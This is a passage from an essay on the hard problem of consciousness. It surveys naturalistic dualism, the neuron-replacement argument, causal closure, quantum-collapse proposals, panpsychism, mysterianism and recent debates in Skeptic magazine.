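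### What philosophers think

David Bourget and Chalmers sent the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to philosophers mostly in English-speaking countries. About 62 per cent of those who answered the question about the hard problem of consciousness accepted or leaned towards the view that there is one, and about 30 per cent said there isn't. Sixteen per cent thought zombies inconceivable, 37 per cent thought them conceivable but impossible, and 24 per cent thought them possible. The 2009 figures on zombies were almost the same, at 16, 36 and 23 per cent.

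When asked for a theory of consciousness, 33 per cent of respondents chose functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity theory, 7.5 per cent panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature) and 4.5 per cent eliminativism, the option closest to Frankish's view. Far more philosophers therefore deny the hard problem than deny experience. Many of those who deny the problem presumably agree with Papineau that identities need no explanation, or think that consciousness is simply a set of functions. Since about half of respondents favoured physicalism about the mind, many physicalists must believe in the hard problem.

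Writers on both sides can give the impression that the other side consists of a few eccentrics, and the survey helps correct this. It doesn't help decide who is right, because illusionists also expect most people who think carefully about their own minds to be convinced that there is a hard problem.

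## Adding experience to the basic facts of nature

Some philosophers conclude that if nobody could derive the facts about experience from the physical facts, experience belongs on the list of basic facts. Chalmers proposed this in 1995 under the name "naturalistic dualism". The view is dualist because it adds experience to the basic physical properties, and naturalistic because he still expects the world to consist of a few basic things that obey simple laws.

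On this view, a theory of consciousness would look more like physics than biology. Biologists explain a heartbeat by describing the parts of the heart, while physicists eventually reach laws they can state but not explain. Nobody has explained why matter exists, but this isn't counted against theories of matter. Chalmers thinks a theory of experience could likewise leave the existence of experience unexplained, as long as its laws specified which physical states come with which experiences.

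### The comparison with electromagnetism

His model is the nineteenth-century addition of charge and electromagnetic forces to physics, which he credits to James Clerk Maxwell and others. The history is a little more complicated, since people had talked about charge long before Maxwell, and Maxwell built mechanical models of a medium that might carry the forces. But physicists eventually stopped looking for an underlying mechanism, and they now have an excellent theory of charge without ever having derived it from mass.

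The comparison with charge is weaker when we consider its effects. Physicists needed electromagnetism because things moved in ways that mechanics alone did not predict, as when a compass needle swings beside a wire carrying a current. Maxwell's equations also predicted waves, whose speed he calculated from electrical measurements to be close to that of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s. Chalmers adds experience for a different reason. In his 1995 paper, he says that the new principles will not interfere with physical laws, which already seem to form a closed system. Experience would therefore not change how anything moves, and it is hard to see what could confirm the new principles as Hertz's waves confirmed Maxwell's equations.

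The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, adds that an electron keeps the same charge for as long as it exists, whereas experiences come and go. The evidence differs too, because anyone can read an ammeter but nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Chalmers admits that this will always make theories of experience more speculative than other scientific theories, but he thinks that people's reports, their knowledge of their own experience and a preference for simple laws are enough to start with.

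Maxwell's example shows that scientists can reasonably add a basic property when they fail to derive something, but the reason to add experience in particular has to come from the arguments about Mary, zombies, and structure and dynamics.

### What a psychophysical law would look like

A psychophysical law would link a physical condition to an experience. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, compare it with Newton's law linking mass to gravity. A body of mass M has a gravitational field of strength GM/r² at a distance r from its centre. Putting in the Earth's mass and radius gives about 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which a dropped cup speeds up. Similarly, a psychophysical law would take a description of the coffee drinker's brain and give the experience of smelling the coffee.

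Their example comes from integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number measuring how much it works as a single whole. The law might be that any system whose number exceeds some threshold has a corresponding experience. However, there is no agreed way to write the experience side of such an equation, because experiences such as the smell of coffee have no units.

Chalmers begins with two principles that he expects any basic law to fit, though he does not regard them as basic laws themselves. According to the principle of structural coherence, experience goes together with awareness, meaning information a person can use directly to control behaviour and make reports. Experience and awareness also share a structure. For example, the colours we experience vary in three ways, and the visual system analyses light along three axes.

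This lets scientists explain some features of experience indirectly. Some colour-blind people have only two working types of cone in their eyes, and can match any colour by mixing two lights, while most people need three. Given the coherence principle, we can infer that their colour experiences vary in fewer ways than other people's. But the inference needs the principle as a premise, just as the anaesthetist needs a premise about which brains feel nothing.

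### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's other principle, organisational invariance, is that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, whether their parts are nerve cells or silicon chips. He argues for it by first supposing that it is false.

Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain, with a chip for every neuron and the same pattern of interaction, would see a ripe tomato as blue where the person sees red. Surgeons could turn the brain into the copy in stages, swapping neurons for chips that do the same local job. If they did it in eleven equal steps, each would replace less than a tenth of the brain. Together the steps change the experience from red to blue, so at least one of them must make a sizeable difference to how the tomato looks.

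Now suppose that at this step the surgeons leave the neurons in place, install the chips beside them and fit a switch between the two. When they flip the switch, the tomato looks different to the person. But the chips send exactly the signals that the neurons sent, so the person never mentions a change, however often the surgeons flip the switch. Chalmers calls these changing experiences "dancing qualia". He finds it very hard to believe that someone attending closely to a tomato could miss such changes, so he concludes that the silicon copy must see red too.

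The person's silence follows from the set-up, however, because the surgeons chose the chips so that nothing the person says could change. The argument works only if we are confident that experience never changes while judgement stays the same, which is close to assuming structural coherence. Chalmers grants that such a case is logically coherent, but considers it about as plausible as the idea that the world began five minutes ago. People who already accept structural coherence have good reason to agree. But someone who thinks, as John Searle did, that consciousness depends on a particular biology could say that the person's judgement becomes false when the chips take over.

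If the principle is true, Levine's alien feels the same pain we do, provided that its D-valves reproduce the organisation of our nervous system in enough detail. The population of China would feel it too if it reproduced that organisation. Chalmers also suggests, as a possible basic law, that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He concedes that even a thermostat might then have some extremely simple experience, and calls the proposal "more of an idea than a theory".

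### Whether physics leaves anything for experience to do

A hand leaves a hot stove because muscles contract, and they contract because nerve cells fire. If physics accounts for each of these events, experience seems unnecessary to explain them, or to explain why the person says "that hurt" or writes a book about consciousness. Many physicalists argue from this that experience is itself physical, since it has physical effects and physical effects have only physical causes. The last premise is called causal closure.

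Carroll's argument rests on what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity where gravity is weak. Physicists have confirmed this theory in collisions where particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electronvolts. Within the framework of modern particle physics, any unknown force strong enough to matter in the brain would already have appeared in experiments, unless physicists have misjudged the range of energies where the theory holds by a factor of over a billion.

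Colliders smash together a few particles at a time, whereas a brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll argues that an electron still obeys the same equations in a brain as in a rock, because in this theory each field responds only to other fields at the same point. Brains are also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. A brain divided into cubes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres across (the electron's Compton wavelength, a natural unit of length here) would have less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

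Carroll therefore asks people who add experience to physics to choose whether it alters what particles do. If they say it does, they should specify how. If it changed the masses or charges of particles in the brain, for example, energy would not be conserved unless something mental made up the difference. If electrons could be happy or sad, these extra states would change how often they scatter off one another, and experiments rule that out. If experience alters nothing, Carroll thinks each person would in effect be a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff", and could never look inside, because anything they learned would affect their behaviour.

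This is a strong argument against any new influence of a familiar kind. But it extends results about small systems to large ones, and Carroll concedes that experiments may not have excluded laws that apply only to complex arrangements of particles. He thinks such laws are very unlikely because they would overturn the principle that fields interact only locally. Closure also does not help anyone derive Q.

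### Why burns feel bad

In 1879 the American philosopher and psychologist William James argued against the view that experience is a by-product with no effects. Adrian Kent restates the argument in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026). Our likes and dislikes seem finely adapted to survival, since burns and hunger feel bad while food and warmth feel good. Natural selection works only on what affects an animal's survival and reproduction. If feelings have no effects, an animal whose burns felt pleasant but who still pulled its paw away would leave just as many offspring, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence that burns hurt.

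Physicalists who identify pain with a brain state can accept all of this, because on their view pain does move the paw. The argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that physics is causally closed and that experiences are something extra with no effects. They have to say that the psychophysical laws happen to attach bad feelings to the states that drive animals away from harm. Structural coherence might explain why a stronger aversion comes with a more intense feeling, but not why the feeling is unpleasant.

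Kent, a physicist, does not think that facts about experience follow from physics, so he cannot give the physicalist's answer. He thinks James's argument suggests new dynamical laws associated with consciousness, and puts the probability of such laws at 0.2. As evidence against them, he cites the success of present physics in describing living things. Nobody has seen any dramatic anomaly, so the new effects would have to be very subtle. One proposal is to look for unexpected outputs from quantum computers.

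His figure is a personal judgement, and he admits that he is still struggling even to sketch a model that would explain why experience is so well adapted. The difficulty is that even if a new law let pain move the paw, we could still ask why pain drives animals away from its cause, since a law on which delight did so would be just as consistent. James's argument requires that the effects of experience suit how it feels, and a new force would not guarantee this.

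### Consciousness and the collapse of quantum states

Quantum mechanics may leave room for such effects. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, which can combine several possible values of a quantity, such as two positions, in a superposition. Until someone measures the particle, its wave function changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. But when someone measures its position, they always find one definite value. Textbooks say that the wave function collapses at random, with probabilities given by a formula called the Born rule, but they don't say exactly what counts as a measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse.

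Wigner proposed that consciousness collapses the wave function. Chalmers and McQueen point out that many physicists dismiss this idea because it is dualist, while many philosophers dismiss dualism because they think physics leaves no role for the mind. Neither objection counts against someone who accepts both views, since experience would then have the physical role of causing collapse.

In their version, consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron in a superposition of two positions reaches a detector. The detector goes into a superposition of two readings, and the observer's eye and the early stages of vision then go into superpositions too. When the superposition reaches the brain states that go with experience, the observer would be about to see both readings at once. At that point the whole system collapses to a state with one reading.

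The simplest form of this theory fails. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, it would behave as though someone were measuring it continuously, and continuous measurement prevents change, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect. Chalmers and McQueen note that on this theory nobody could ever wake up from a nap. The effect arises because an unmeasured system passes from one state to another by turning gradually through superpositions, like a pointer turning through 90 degrees. A measurement at angle θ finds the original state with probability cos²θ, and when it does, the pointer returns to the start. With ten evenly spaced measurements, each comes after a turn of 9 degrees, and the chance of finding no change every time is (cos²9°)¹⁰, or about 78 per cent. With a hundred measurements it is about 98 per cent, and with continuous measurement change becomes impossible.

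So they suggest instead that superpositions of consciousness can occur but are unstable. Experimenters could test versions of this proposal, because a system that collapses will not show the interference that superpositions produce. In 2019 a team detected interference in molecules of around 2,000 atoms, which counts against the idea that very simple matter is conscious and quickly collapses. Quantum computers could soon test the version based on integrated information theory, since that theory assigns some consciousness even to a pair of units that keep swapping states. The decisive experiment would isolate a person and put them into a superposition of two experiences, which may never be possible.

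*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of recent work, describes the hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse as "discredited". It repeats the physicist John Bell's joke about whether the world's wave function had to wait billions of years for the first single-celled creature, or perhaps for someone with a PhD. Chalmers and McQueen do not endorse the hypothesis either, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, in which wave functions never collapse.

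Even if the theory were true, it would not give experience the role that James intended. If collapses follow the Born rule, consciousness makes something definite happen but does not make an intelligent action any more likely than a random choice would. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this objection, but answer that consciousness would still be the actual cause, even though one could describe the pattern of outcomes without mentioning it. To make an animal more likely to pull its paw from a fire, experience would have to change the probabilities. Carroll writes that the probability of a result *a*, ordinarily |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is the part of the wave function for that result, would then also depend on some mental quantity Mₐ. He calls this a wild modification of physics, and nobody has given a formula for it.

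### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Russellian monists try to avoid having to say that experience either interferes with physics or does nothing. A chess manual explains how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that physics likewise reveals only "certain mathematical characteristics of the material with which it deals", and the astronomer Arthur Eddington called the physical atom "a schedule of pointer readings". Aleksiev (2021) quotes both to explain the view in *Explanatory Gaps against Physicalism and Panpsychism*.

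Suppose mass is whatever makes things hard to accelerate, and this turns out to be an experience or something that gives rise to experience. Then experience already moves an animal's paw, and physicists have been describing its effects under names such as "mass" and "charge". The laws of physics stay the same, and causal closure still holds.

Carroll objects that Russellian monism amounts to the view that experience changes nothing. If a physical state always produces the same mental state, which always produces the same behaviour, we can predict the behaviour equally well without mentioning the mental state. Carroll is right about prediction, but Russellian monism is a claim about what causes the behaviour, and the same equations could describe different causes. *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (Simpson, 2024) also replies to Carroll, arguing that intrinsically mental aspects of reality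 need not modify the known laws or violate closure. Simpson's own theory is that the cosmos as a whole has mental properties and develops towards ends that it intends.

Because the view is compatible with every experiment, no experiment supports it over its rivals. It is also unclear whether the view answers James. If the laws describe only the role that an inner nature plays, a different nature could play the same role but feel quite different, so one can still ask why the nature of a burn is painful.

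### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Panpsychists think that if matter has an inner nature, it consists of experience, because experience is the only thing whose inner nature we seem to know. Many of them think electrons have some extremely simple kind of experience, though they do not usually think that tables have feelings. Others, called cosmopsychists, start with a single conscious universe and treat human minds as aspects of it. These views avoid Levine's worry about basic facts that first appear in brains.

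In *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit, 2026), Goff, one of the best-known defenders of panpsychism, says that his case combines what we know about consciousness "from the inside" with a claim about the kind of explanation that physical science gives. He asks whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it is like to see red. This is the same situation as Mary's, so a physicalist who was not persuaded by her case has no new reason to become a panpsychist.

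A panpsychist who *is* persuaded by the Mary and zombie arguments faces the combination problem, which is to explain how many tiny experiences could add up to one person smelling coffee. William James raised a version of it in 1890. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and having each think of his word as hard as he can, and he concluded that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence.

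Aleksiev sets out the problem in the same form as the zombie argument. It seems conceivable that the basic experiences could be exactly as they are while nobody smells coffee, because any number of simple subjects might exist without forming a further subject. If what is conceivable is possible, the basic experiences do not determine ours, and this kind of panpsychism is false. Cosmopsychists instead have to explain how one universal subject could contain many separate subjects who do not know each other's minds.

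Panpsychists can reply that going from experience to experience is a smaller step than going from no experience to experience. Galen Strawson argues roughly this, saying that his view makes human experience less mysterious than physicalism does. That may be right, but even if the perfect reasoner knew the inner nature of every particle in the coffee drinker's brain, it apparently still could not derive whether the drinker was smelling anything.

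### Getting physics out of experience

Aleksiev also thinks that panpsychists have a hard problem in reverse. If the world is made only of experiences, someone who knew everything about those experiences should be able to deduce that there are physical things with the structure physicists describe.

His test case is spacetime. In ordinary space, the distance between two different points is always greater than zero. In relativity, physicists measure the separation of two events by taking the square of the distance light could travel in the time between them and subtracting the square of the distance in space. A solar flare and an astronomer's sighting of it on Earth are about 150 million kilometres and 500 seconds apart. Light travels that distance in that time, so the result is zero. If two events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in the time between them, the result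 is negative.

Aleksiev argues that no human experience has this structure. A patch of red has no built-in distances, and even a complex visual scene has nothing corresponding to a zero or negative separation. If the basic experiences resemble ours in this respect, someone could know everything about them and still not be able to deduce that spacetime is as Einstein described it.

The weakest step is the assumption about resemblance. Nobody knows what an electron's experience would be like, so a panpsychist can say that the basic experiences have the structure of spacetime although ours do not. But this reply gives up much of panpsychism's appeal, which was that we know from our own case what the inner nature of matter is like. Some panpsychists consider treating spacetime as basic alongside experience, but that would bring back two kinds of basic fact. Aleksiev concludes that physicalism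 and panpsychism are both false, though he hopes that Russell's framework might work with some other kind of inner nature.

### Facts that hold only from one point of view

Everyone discussed so far, from Dennett to Chalmers, assumes a single objective world and disagrees about what is in it. DeBrota and List (2026) question that assumption in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. On their account, Chalmers's comparison with Maxwell goes wrong because Maxwell added to the list of what the objective world contains, whereas experience may not belong on that list at all.

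Christian List uses the example of seeing a beige computer screen. The statement "Christian is seeing a beige screen" is true for everyone at that time. From his point of view, "I am seeing a beige screen" is also true, but it is not true for a reader looking at something else. Most philosophers say that both statements express the same impersonal fact. List and a few others think that reality includes first-personal facts, which hold only from a subject's point of view.

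First-personal facts are hard to fit into one world if there is more than one conscious subject. Suppose I am seeing a beige screen and the reader is not. If first-personal facts are real, then it is a fact that I am seeing a beige screen and, because of the reader's experience, also a fact that I am not. A single coherent world cannot contain both facts unless they hold only relative to someone. Few people would avoid this problem by deciding that they are the only conscious subject.

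If each fact holds only relative to a person, a complete list of what is true relative to Christian, John and Alice still leaves out which of them I am. Kit Fine, whose work inspired the argument, preferred to say that reality is incoherent as a whole but made up of coherent fragments, which means giving up much of ordinary logic and probability theory. List prefers many worlds, one centred on each subject. He compares reality to a library with a book for every subject, where the chapters that all the books share describe what we call the objective world. DeBrota and List find a similar conflict in quantum mechanics between the reality of measurement results and a single objective world, though they do not claim to solve either puzzle with the other.

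List's view is extravagant, since it multiplies worlds and treats the world of physics as an abstraction from them. DeBrota and List say that the view is justified only if it explains more than its rivals do, and it isn't obvious that it explains experience. Chalmers and Jackson already allow the perfect reasoner to know which person they are, and that does not seem to help them deduce how coffee smells. First-personal facts might explain why a complete impersonal description leaves out which of the people in it I am. But we would still need a law that explains why there is a first-personal world for the coffee drinker's brain and none for the cup.

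## Whether a question physics cannot settle is worth studying

Every proposal for adding experience to the basic facts of nature is speculative, and no experiment has yet favoured one of them. Someone could reasonably conclude that scientists and philosophers have better things to do. Chalmers concluded the opposite in 1995. Having argued that no physical account would explain experience, he wrote that this "is not the place to give up" and went looking for another kind of explanation. He did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

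1. Experience is a datum, something that a complete account of the world has to include.
2. Complete physics would not imply it.
3. When accepted theory does not imply a real phenomenon, either the theory or our concepts need to change.
4. Some methods can tell the candidate changes apart.

If all of this is right, people have a good reason to investigate experience. That reason doesn't guarantee an answer or determine how much time and money the search deserves.

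Moral truths are consistent with the claim that theories or concepts must change. Suppose it is true that cruelty is wrong. Many philosophers doubt that the perfect reasoner could deduce this from P, and few if any of them ask physicists for a new law. Instead, some add moral facts to the physical ones, and others say that moral words function differently from words like "heavy", so nobody should have expected a deduction. The argument allows both responses. Physicalists who blame the gap on phenomenal concepts also propose a change in our account of concepts, so the argument does not favour dualism.

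### If the question is confused

Dennett and Patricia Churchland deny that experience, as something beyond what the brain does, is among the data to be explained. Kent argues that physicists cannot claim a complete account of the world while leaving out consciousness, because all their evidence comes through it. This argument is unlikely to persuade Dennett, who could reply that evidence is information, which an automatic telescope collects without experiencing anything. The dispute depends on whether people really observe their own experience.

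Even if Dennett is right, researchers need not drop the subject. Biochemists ended vitalism by working out how living things grow and reproduce. The claim that people are confused about experience is also a claim about human psychology, so it needs evidence. An illusionist still has to find the mechanism that makes brain states seem to have felt qualities. A physicalist who relies on phenomenal concepts has to show that human brains form concepts the way the theory describes.

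People who want to explain the explanatory gap away need research at least as much as people who take it at face value. We dismiss many mistakes without studying where they come from. Astronomers reject astrology without a theory of why people believe in it, because people can compare horoscopes with what happens, and the horoscopes fail. Nobody can check from outside whether a pain really hurts, so much of the case for calling experience an illusion depends on explaining how the illusion arises.

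### "We shall not know"

Others think the question makes sense but that nobody will ever answer it. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave the most famous statement of this view in an 1872 lecture to German scientists and doctors, translated as *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*.

Du Bois-Reymond began with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of a mind that knows the position of every atom and every force acting on it, and can calculate the whole future. He called such knowledge "astronomical". If we had astronomical knowledge of a muscle or a fertilised egg, he said, we would understand its contraction or growth as well as we understand the movements of the planets. If we had it of a brain, we would know exactly which atoms moved when someone enjoyed music, but not why it should matter to a number of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms how they lie and move. He thought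 we could fully explain a person in dreamless sleep, but not the first faint image of a dream.

Du Bois-Reymond thought experience came only from the brain. Suppose someone assembled a copy of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon, with every atom in its place and moving at the right speed. Du Bois-Reymond thought the copy would have Caesar's sensations and ambitions, but that even whoever assembled it could not understand how the atoms produced them.

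Emil du Bois-Reymond ended his 1872 lecture with the word "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we shall not know". He applied it there to the nature of matter and force, though he had already said that material conditions could never explain consciousness. In an 1880 speech he also applied it to the origin of sensation.

The botanist Carl Nägeli objected, according to Joseph Dietzgen's 1878 account, that du Bois-Reymond counted as knowledge only what can be reduced to the mechanics of indivisible atoms, and then said that there are no such atoms. By that standard nobody knows anything about nature, so our ignorance of consciousness isn't special. This is a fair criticism of the standard, but it doesn't refute the contrast du Bois-Reymond relied on, that knowing how the particles move would satisfactorily explain a muscle but not a pain. One can accept that contrast whatever the particles turn out to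 be.

Du Bois-Reymond's reasoning is close to Chalmers's. He wrote that "motion can only produce motion", and Chalmers writes that dynamics yields only more dynamics. They draw opposite conclusions because du Bois-Reymond thought that astronomical knowledge was the best we could ever have, while Chalmers thinks that where such knowledge fails, scientists can look for basic laws linking physical states to experience. Du Bois-Reymond did mention one alternative, that his two mysteries might be one, so that someone who understood the nature of matter would also see how it could feel and think. He called this the simplest hypothesis but thought it idle to pursue. Russellian monists have since discussed it at length.

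Du Bois-Reymond did not tell physiologists to stop work. He thought it would be "a great triumph of human knowledge" to be able to say which atoms move in which nerves when a person has a given experience. The historian Merz (1906) summed up his teaching in four Latin words, *ignoramus, ignorabimus, dubitemus, laboremus* (we do not know, we shall not know, let us doubt, let us work).

### Minds that cannot reach the answer

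Du Bois-Reymond thought that no mind, however powerful, could explain experience. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), suggests that the limit lies in human minds. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains experience without anything miraculous, and that humans are closed to that property.

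McGinn considers two places where we might look for this property. One is our own experience, but introspection shows us an ache without showing how it depends on the brain. The other is the brain itself, which our senses present as laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make it intelligible that a brain feels anything. Scientists can form concepts of things they cannot see, as they did with molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects, but smaller versions of brain parts would leave us just as puzzled. And if scientists infer hidden properties to explain what they observe in brains, they will infer only what those observations require, which is never experience.

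McGinn also uses Nagel's example of the bat. If we had the full theory, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. That would require grasping what those experiences are like, which humans cannot do.

The bat argument shows at most that humans cannot have a theory covering every creature. A theory of human experience may still be possible, and it would be a large achievement. The weakness of the argument about introspection and the brain is that it treats the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers use them together, for example when they stimulate a nerve and ask the person what it feels like. They want to explain why brain activity and experience go together, and McGinn does not show that concepts invented for that purpose would have to resemble our concepts of either.

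Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, says that McGinn's thesis expresses an intuition rather than an argument, and that McGinn himself acknowledges this. That seems harsh on the 1989 paper, which does give arguments. But at a crucial point McGinn only invites readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) states a further objection in its title. People may be able to discover and use a theory even if they cannot find it intuitively satisfying, as physicists do with quantum mechanics.

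McGinn believes his view is good news because, if the mystery comes from our own limitations, nothing in nature is miraculous. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* also suggests that if we could map the limits of our minds, we could set aside the problems that lie outside them. That would be an excellent reason to drop the question, but nobody has mapped those limits, and doing so would require studying the human mind in great detail. McGinn himself calls the long history of failure "scarcely conclusive" as evidence that the problem is beyond us.

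### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could measure the distances, sizes and motions of the stars but could never find out what the stars were made of. His reasoning seemed sound, since chemists needed samples and nobody could fetch a piece of a star.

In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen in Heidelberg realised that they could tell what a star is made of from its light, without a sample. The sodium in a salted flame gives off yellow light at two wavelengths close to 589 nanometres. Sunlight spread out by a prism has two dark lines at the same wavelengths. Kirchhoff concluded that sodium vapour around the Sun was absorbing them. Astronomers soon found the lines of familiar elements in the light of other stars, and in 1925 Cecilia Payne worked out that stars are mostly hydrogen.

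The story shows that people can be proved wrong within a few decades about what is permanently unknowable. But Comte thought only that we would always lack the data, which a new instrument then supplied. Du Bois-Reymond said we would not understand consciousness even with all the data about the brain that there could ever be, so no instrument could refute him.

Comte's mistake is closer to the one someone may be making if they say we can never know whether an octopus feels pain. But Bunsen could put salt in a flame, see both the sodium and its light, and then look for the same light elsewhere. A researcher can match brain states with experiences only in their own case or in people whose reports they trust, and nobody has independently established that an octopus feels pain.

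McGinn mentions a closer parallel in John Locke, who thought our ideas of matter were so tied to our senses that we could never have a true science of it. Locke compared trying to say what solidity ultimately is to trying to cure a blind man by talking to him. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. Physicists can explain why a hand doesn't pass through a table, largely by a quantum rule that prevents electrons from sharing the same state. A Russellian monist would say that Locke was half right, because this explains what solid things do but not what they are in themselves.

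It is also easy to remember the wrong predictions that something is impossible and forget the right ones. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses. Physicists are equally confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. But the first claim rests on a proof and the second on a very well-tested law, and neither du Bois-Reymond nor McGinn has anything as strong.

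Chalmers argues that science's past successes are poor evidence that it will explain experience, because they all explained structure and function, and experience is neither. If he is right, Comte's failure is poor evidence as well. Anyone who thinks experience is unlike every earlier problem has to judge it without much help from history.

### What physicists have said

Some well-known physicists accept the gap. Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the Standard Model, hoped for a final theory from which all other laws of nature would follow. A review of his book *Dreams of a Final Theory* in The New York Review of Books (1993) describes such a theory as governing every action of matter, including "the (non-random) activities of our very selves". Feeling pain is hardly an activity in this sense, so a theory could govern all our activities without implying that anyone feels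 anything.

In a magazine article that sjayana (2005) reposted in *A Scientist's View of Consciousness*, Chalmers reports Weinberg's concession that the existence of consciousness does not seem derivable from physical laws. Weinberg argued in defence that physics might eventually explain its "objective correlate". But according to the journalist John Horgan, in *Steven Weinberg's Pointless Final Theory*, Weinberg also listed consciousness with turbulence and life as complex phenomena that need theories of their own. Turbulence is hard because the calculations are enormous, and nobody thinks a perfect reasoner would have trouble with it. If consciousness were hard in the same way, it would be derivable in principle, and Weinberg would have had no reason to concede that it does not seem to be.

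The string theorist Edward Witten said more bluntly in an interview, "I think consciousness will remain a mystery" (quoted in Scientific American's *World's Smartest Physicist Thinks Science Can't Crack Consciousness*). He expected biologists and perhaps physicists to understand much better how the brain works, but not why consciousness accompanies its workings. He found it much easier to imagine understanding the Big Bang than understanding consciousness. According to *The Incredible Consciousness of Edward Witten*, he could not think of any extension of physics that would help, not even the new quantum mechanics that Penrose wants.

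Sean Carroll, in *The Big Questions* (2015), agrees with Witten that the problem gives no reason to change the laws of physics, but is more optimistic that people will understand consciousness in a reasonable time. By contrast, Avshalom Elitzur, a physicist known for his work on quantum measurement, argued in an interview with Shermer (2026), in *Does Consciousness Break the Laws of Physics?*, that explaining consciousness may require changing the laws.

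Such remarks show that someone can know a great deal of physics and still not see how experience could follow from it. They are weak evidence that experience does not follow, since Witten was reporting what he finds easy or hard to imagine, which Churchland thinks people should not rely on.

### Two essays from 2026

Michael Shermer, who interviewed Elitzur, edits *Skeptic*, which published two opposing essays on the hard problem in September 2026. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, Shermer (2026) calls it a "known unknowable". He thinks it is logically impossible to solve, because nothing can be both A and not A, so nobody can be a human and a dolphin at once. If a person turned into a dolphin, the result would just be a dolphin.

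This is true, but the hard problem would arise even if humans were the only animals. The coffee drinker already has human experiences and still can't say why certain nerve signals come with them. McGinn had told Shermer something similar years before, in a conversation that Shermer published in *Mysterianism Redux*. McGinn explained that Nagel's argument is about concepts. A person can have the concept of an elephant without being one, but can have the concept of a kind of experience only by having that kind of experience. The argument does not depend on whether humans could have a bat's experiences, which perhaps they could if someone gave them the relevant parts of a bat's brain.

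Whittenberger (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, relies on evidence that injuries, drugs and sleep change people's mental states. He expects scientists to find the exact pattern of nerve activity that goes with each experience. In a follow-up, *Brain-Dependent Dualism* (2026), he imagines finding these patterns with a "brainscope" made of billions of tiny robots that attach to neurons and signal whenever the neurons fire. He answers the question of how brain activity can trigger feelings at all with "It just does! It is a brute fact." He adds that it could not have been otherwise, and that explanation stops there.

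The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Whittenberger calls the problem soluble because he thinks scientists can find out which brain states go with which experiences. He does not expect anyone to explain why they go together, which is the part Chalmers calls hard. His position is close to Chalmers's proposal of basic laws, except that Whittenberger says the link could not have been different and gives no argument for this.

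Whittenberger quotes Shermer as saying that neural activity simply *is* qualia. If so, it is strange for Shermer to call the problem insoluble, since Papineau would say that nothing is left to explain. Whittenberger himself thinks that the brain *produces* experience and is not identical to it. In his reply, *What's It Like to Be a Dolphin?* (2026), Shermer says only that the problem is very likely unknowable, and that he could be wrong.

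### Theories that nobody can fully test

Whittenberger says proof of his view will have to wait for the brainscope. But the brainscope could not prove it, because any pattern of firing it found to accompany pain would fit equally well with Shermer's view that the firing is the pain.

This gives some support to people who dismiss the subject because its theories are untestable. Chalmers replies that theories nobody can conclusively test can still be better or worse by other standards, such as simplicity and fit with what we know in other fields.

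Suppose that under one proposed law, a certain pattern of neural firing comes with pain. A rival law is the same except that it exempts people born after 2050. No report from anyone alive today could distinguish the two, but everyone would choose the first because it is simpler. Physicists reject pointless exceptions to the law of gravity for the same reason. Simplicity is less help in choosing between the theory that pain is identical to the firing and the theory that a law connects them, because philosophers disagree about whether the simpler theory leaves something out.

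Existing methods can therefore distinguish some of the candidate changes, but not all of them. Observations can count against a theory that links experience to the wrong brain process, and some proposals make predictions about physics. Kent, for example, suggests experiments in which two people far apart directly watch measurements on entangled particles, to test whether human observers cause departures from quantum predictions. The choice between dualism and physicalism will probably remain a matter of argument.

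### Waiting for the easier problems

Koch's 1992 proposal to leave subjective feelings aside for the moment was sensible advice for a young neuroscientist. Chalmers considers the easy problems some of the most interesting unsolved problems in cognitive science. He says the worst criticisms of a researcher who sticks to them are that the choice is unambitious and that people may mistake the results for an explanation of experience.

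Postponing the hard problem is less sensible as advice to everyone, since the easy problems may take a century or two. Waiting that long would make sense if solving them also solved the hard problem or made it disappear, as Dennett expects. Chalmers thinks the hard problem would remain. Deciding who is right requires asking whether explaining all the functions would leave anything out, which is the question Koch wanted to postpone.

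Experimenters can't put off every question about experience either. If Koch hoped to learn about consciousness by studying how people see a cappuccino and reach for it, he was assuming that these abilities go with experience. The assumption is plausible, but someone has to defend it and look for exceptions. Koch eventually took up the postponed question himself, in a 2012 book that Shermer quotes, asking how the "squishy stuff" of the brain can trigger feelings.

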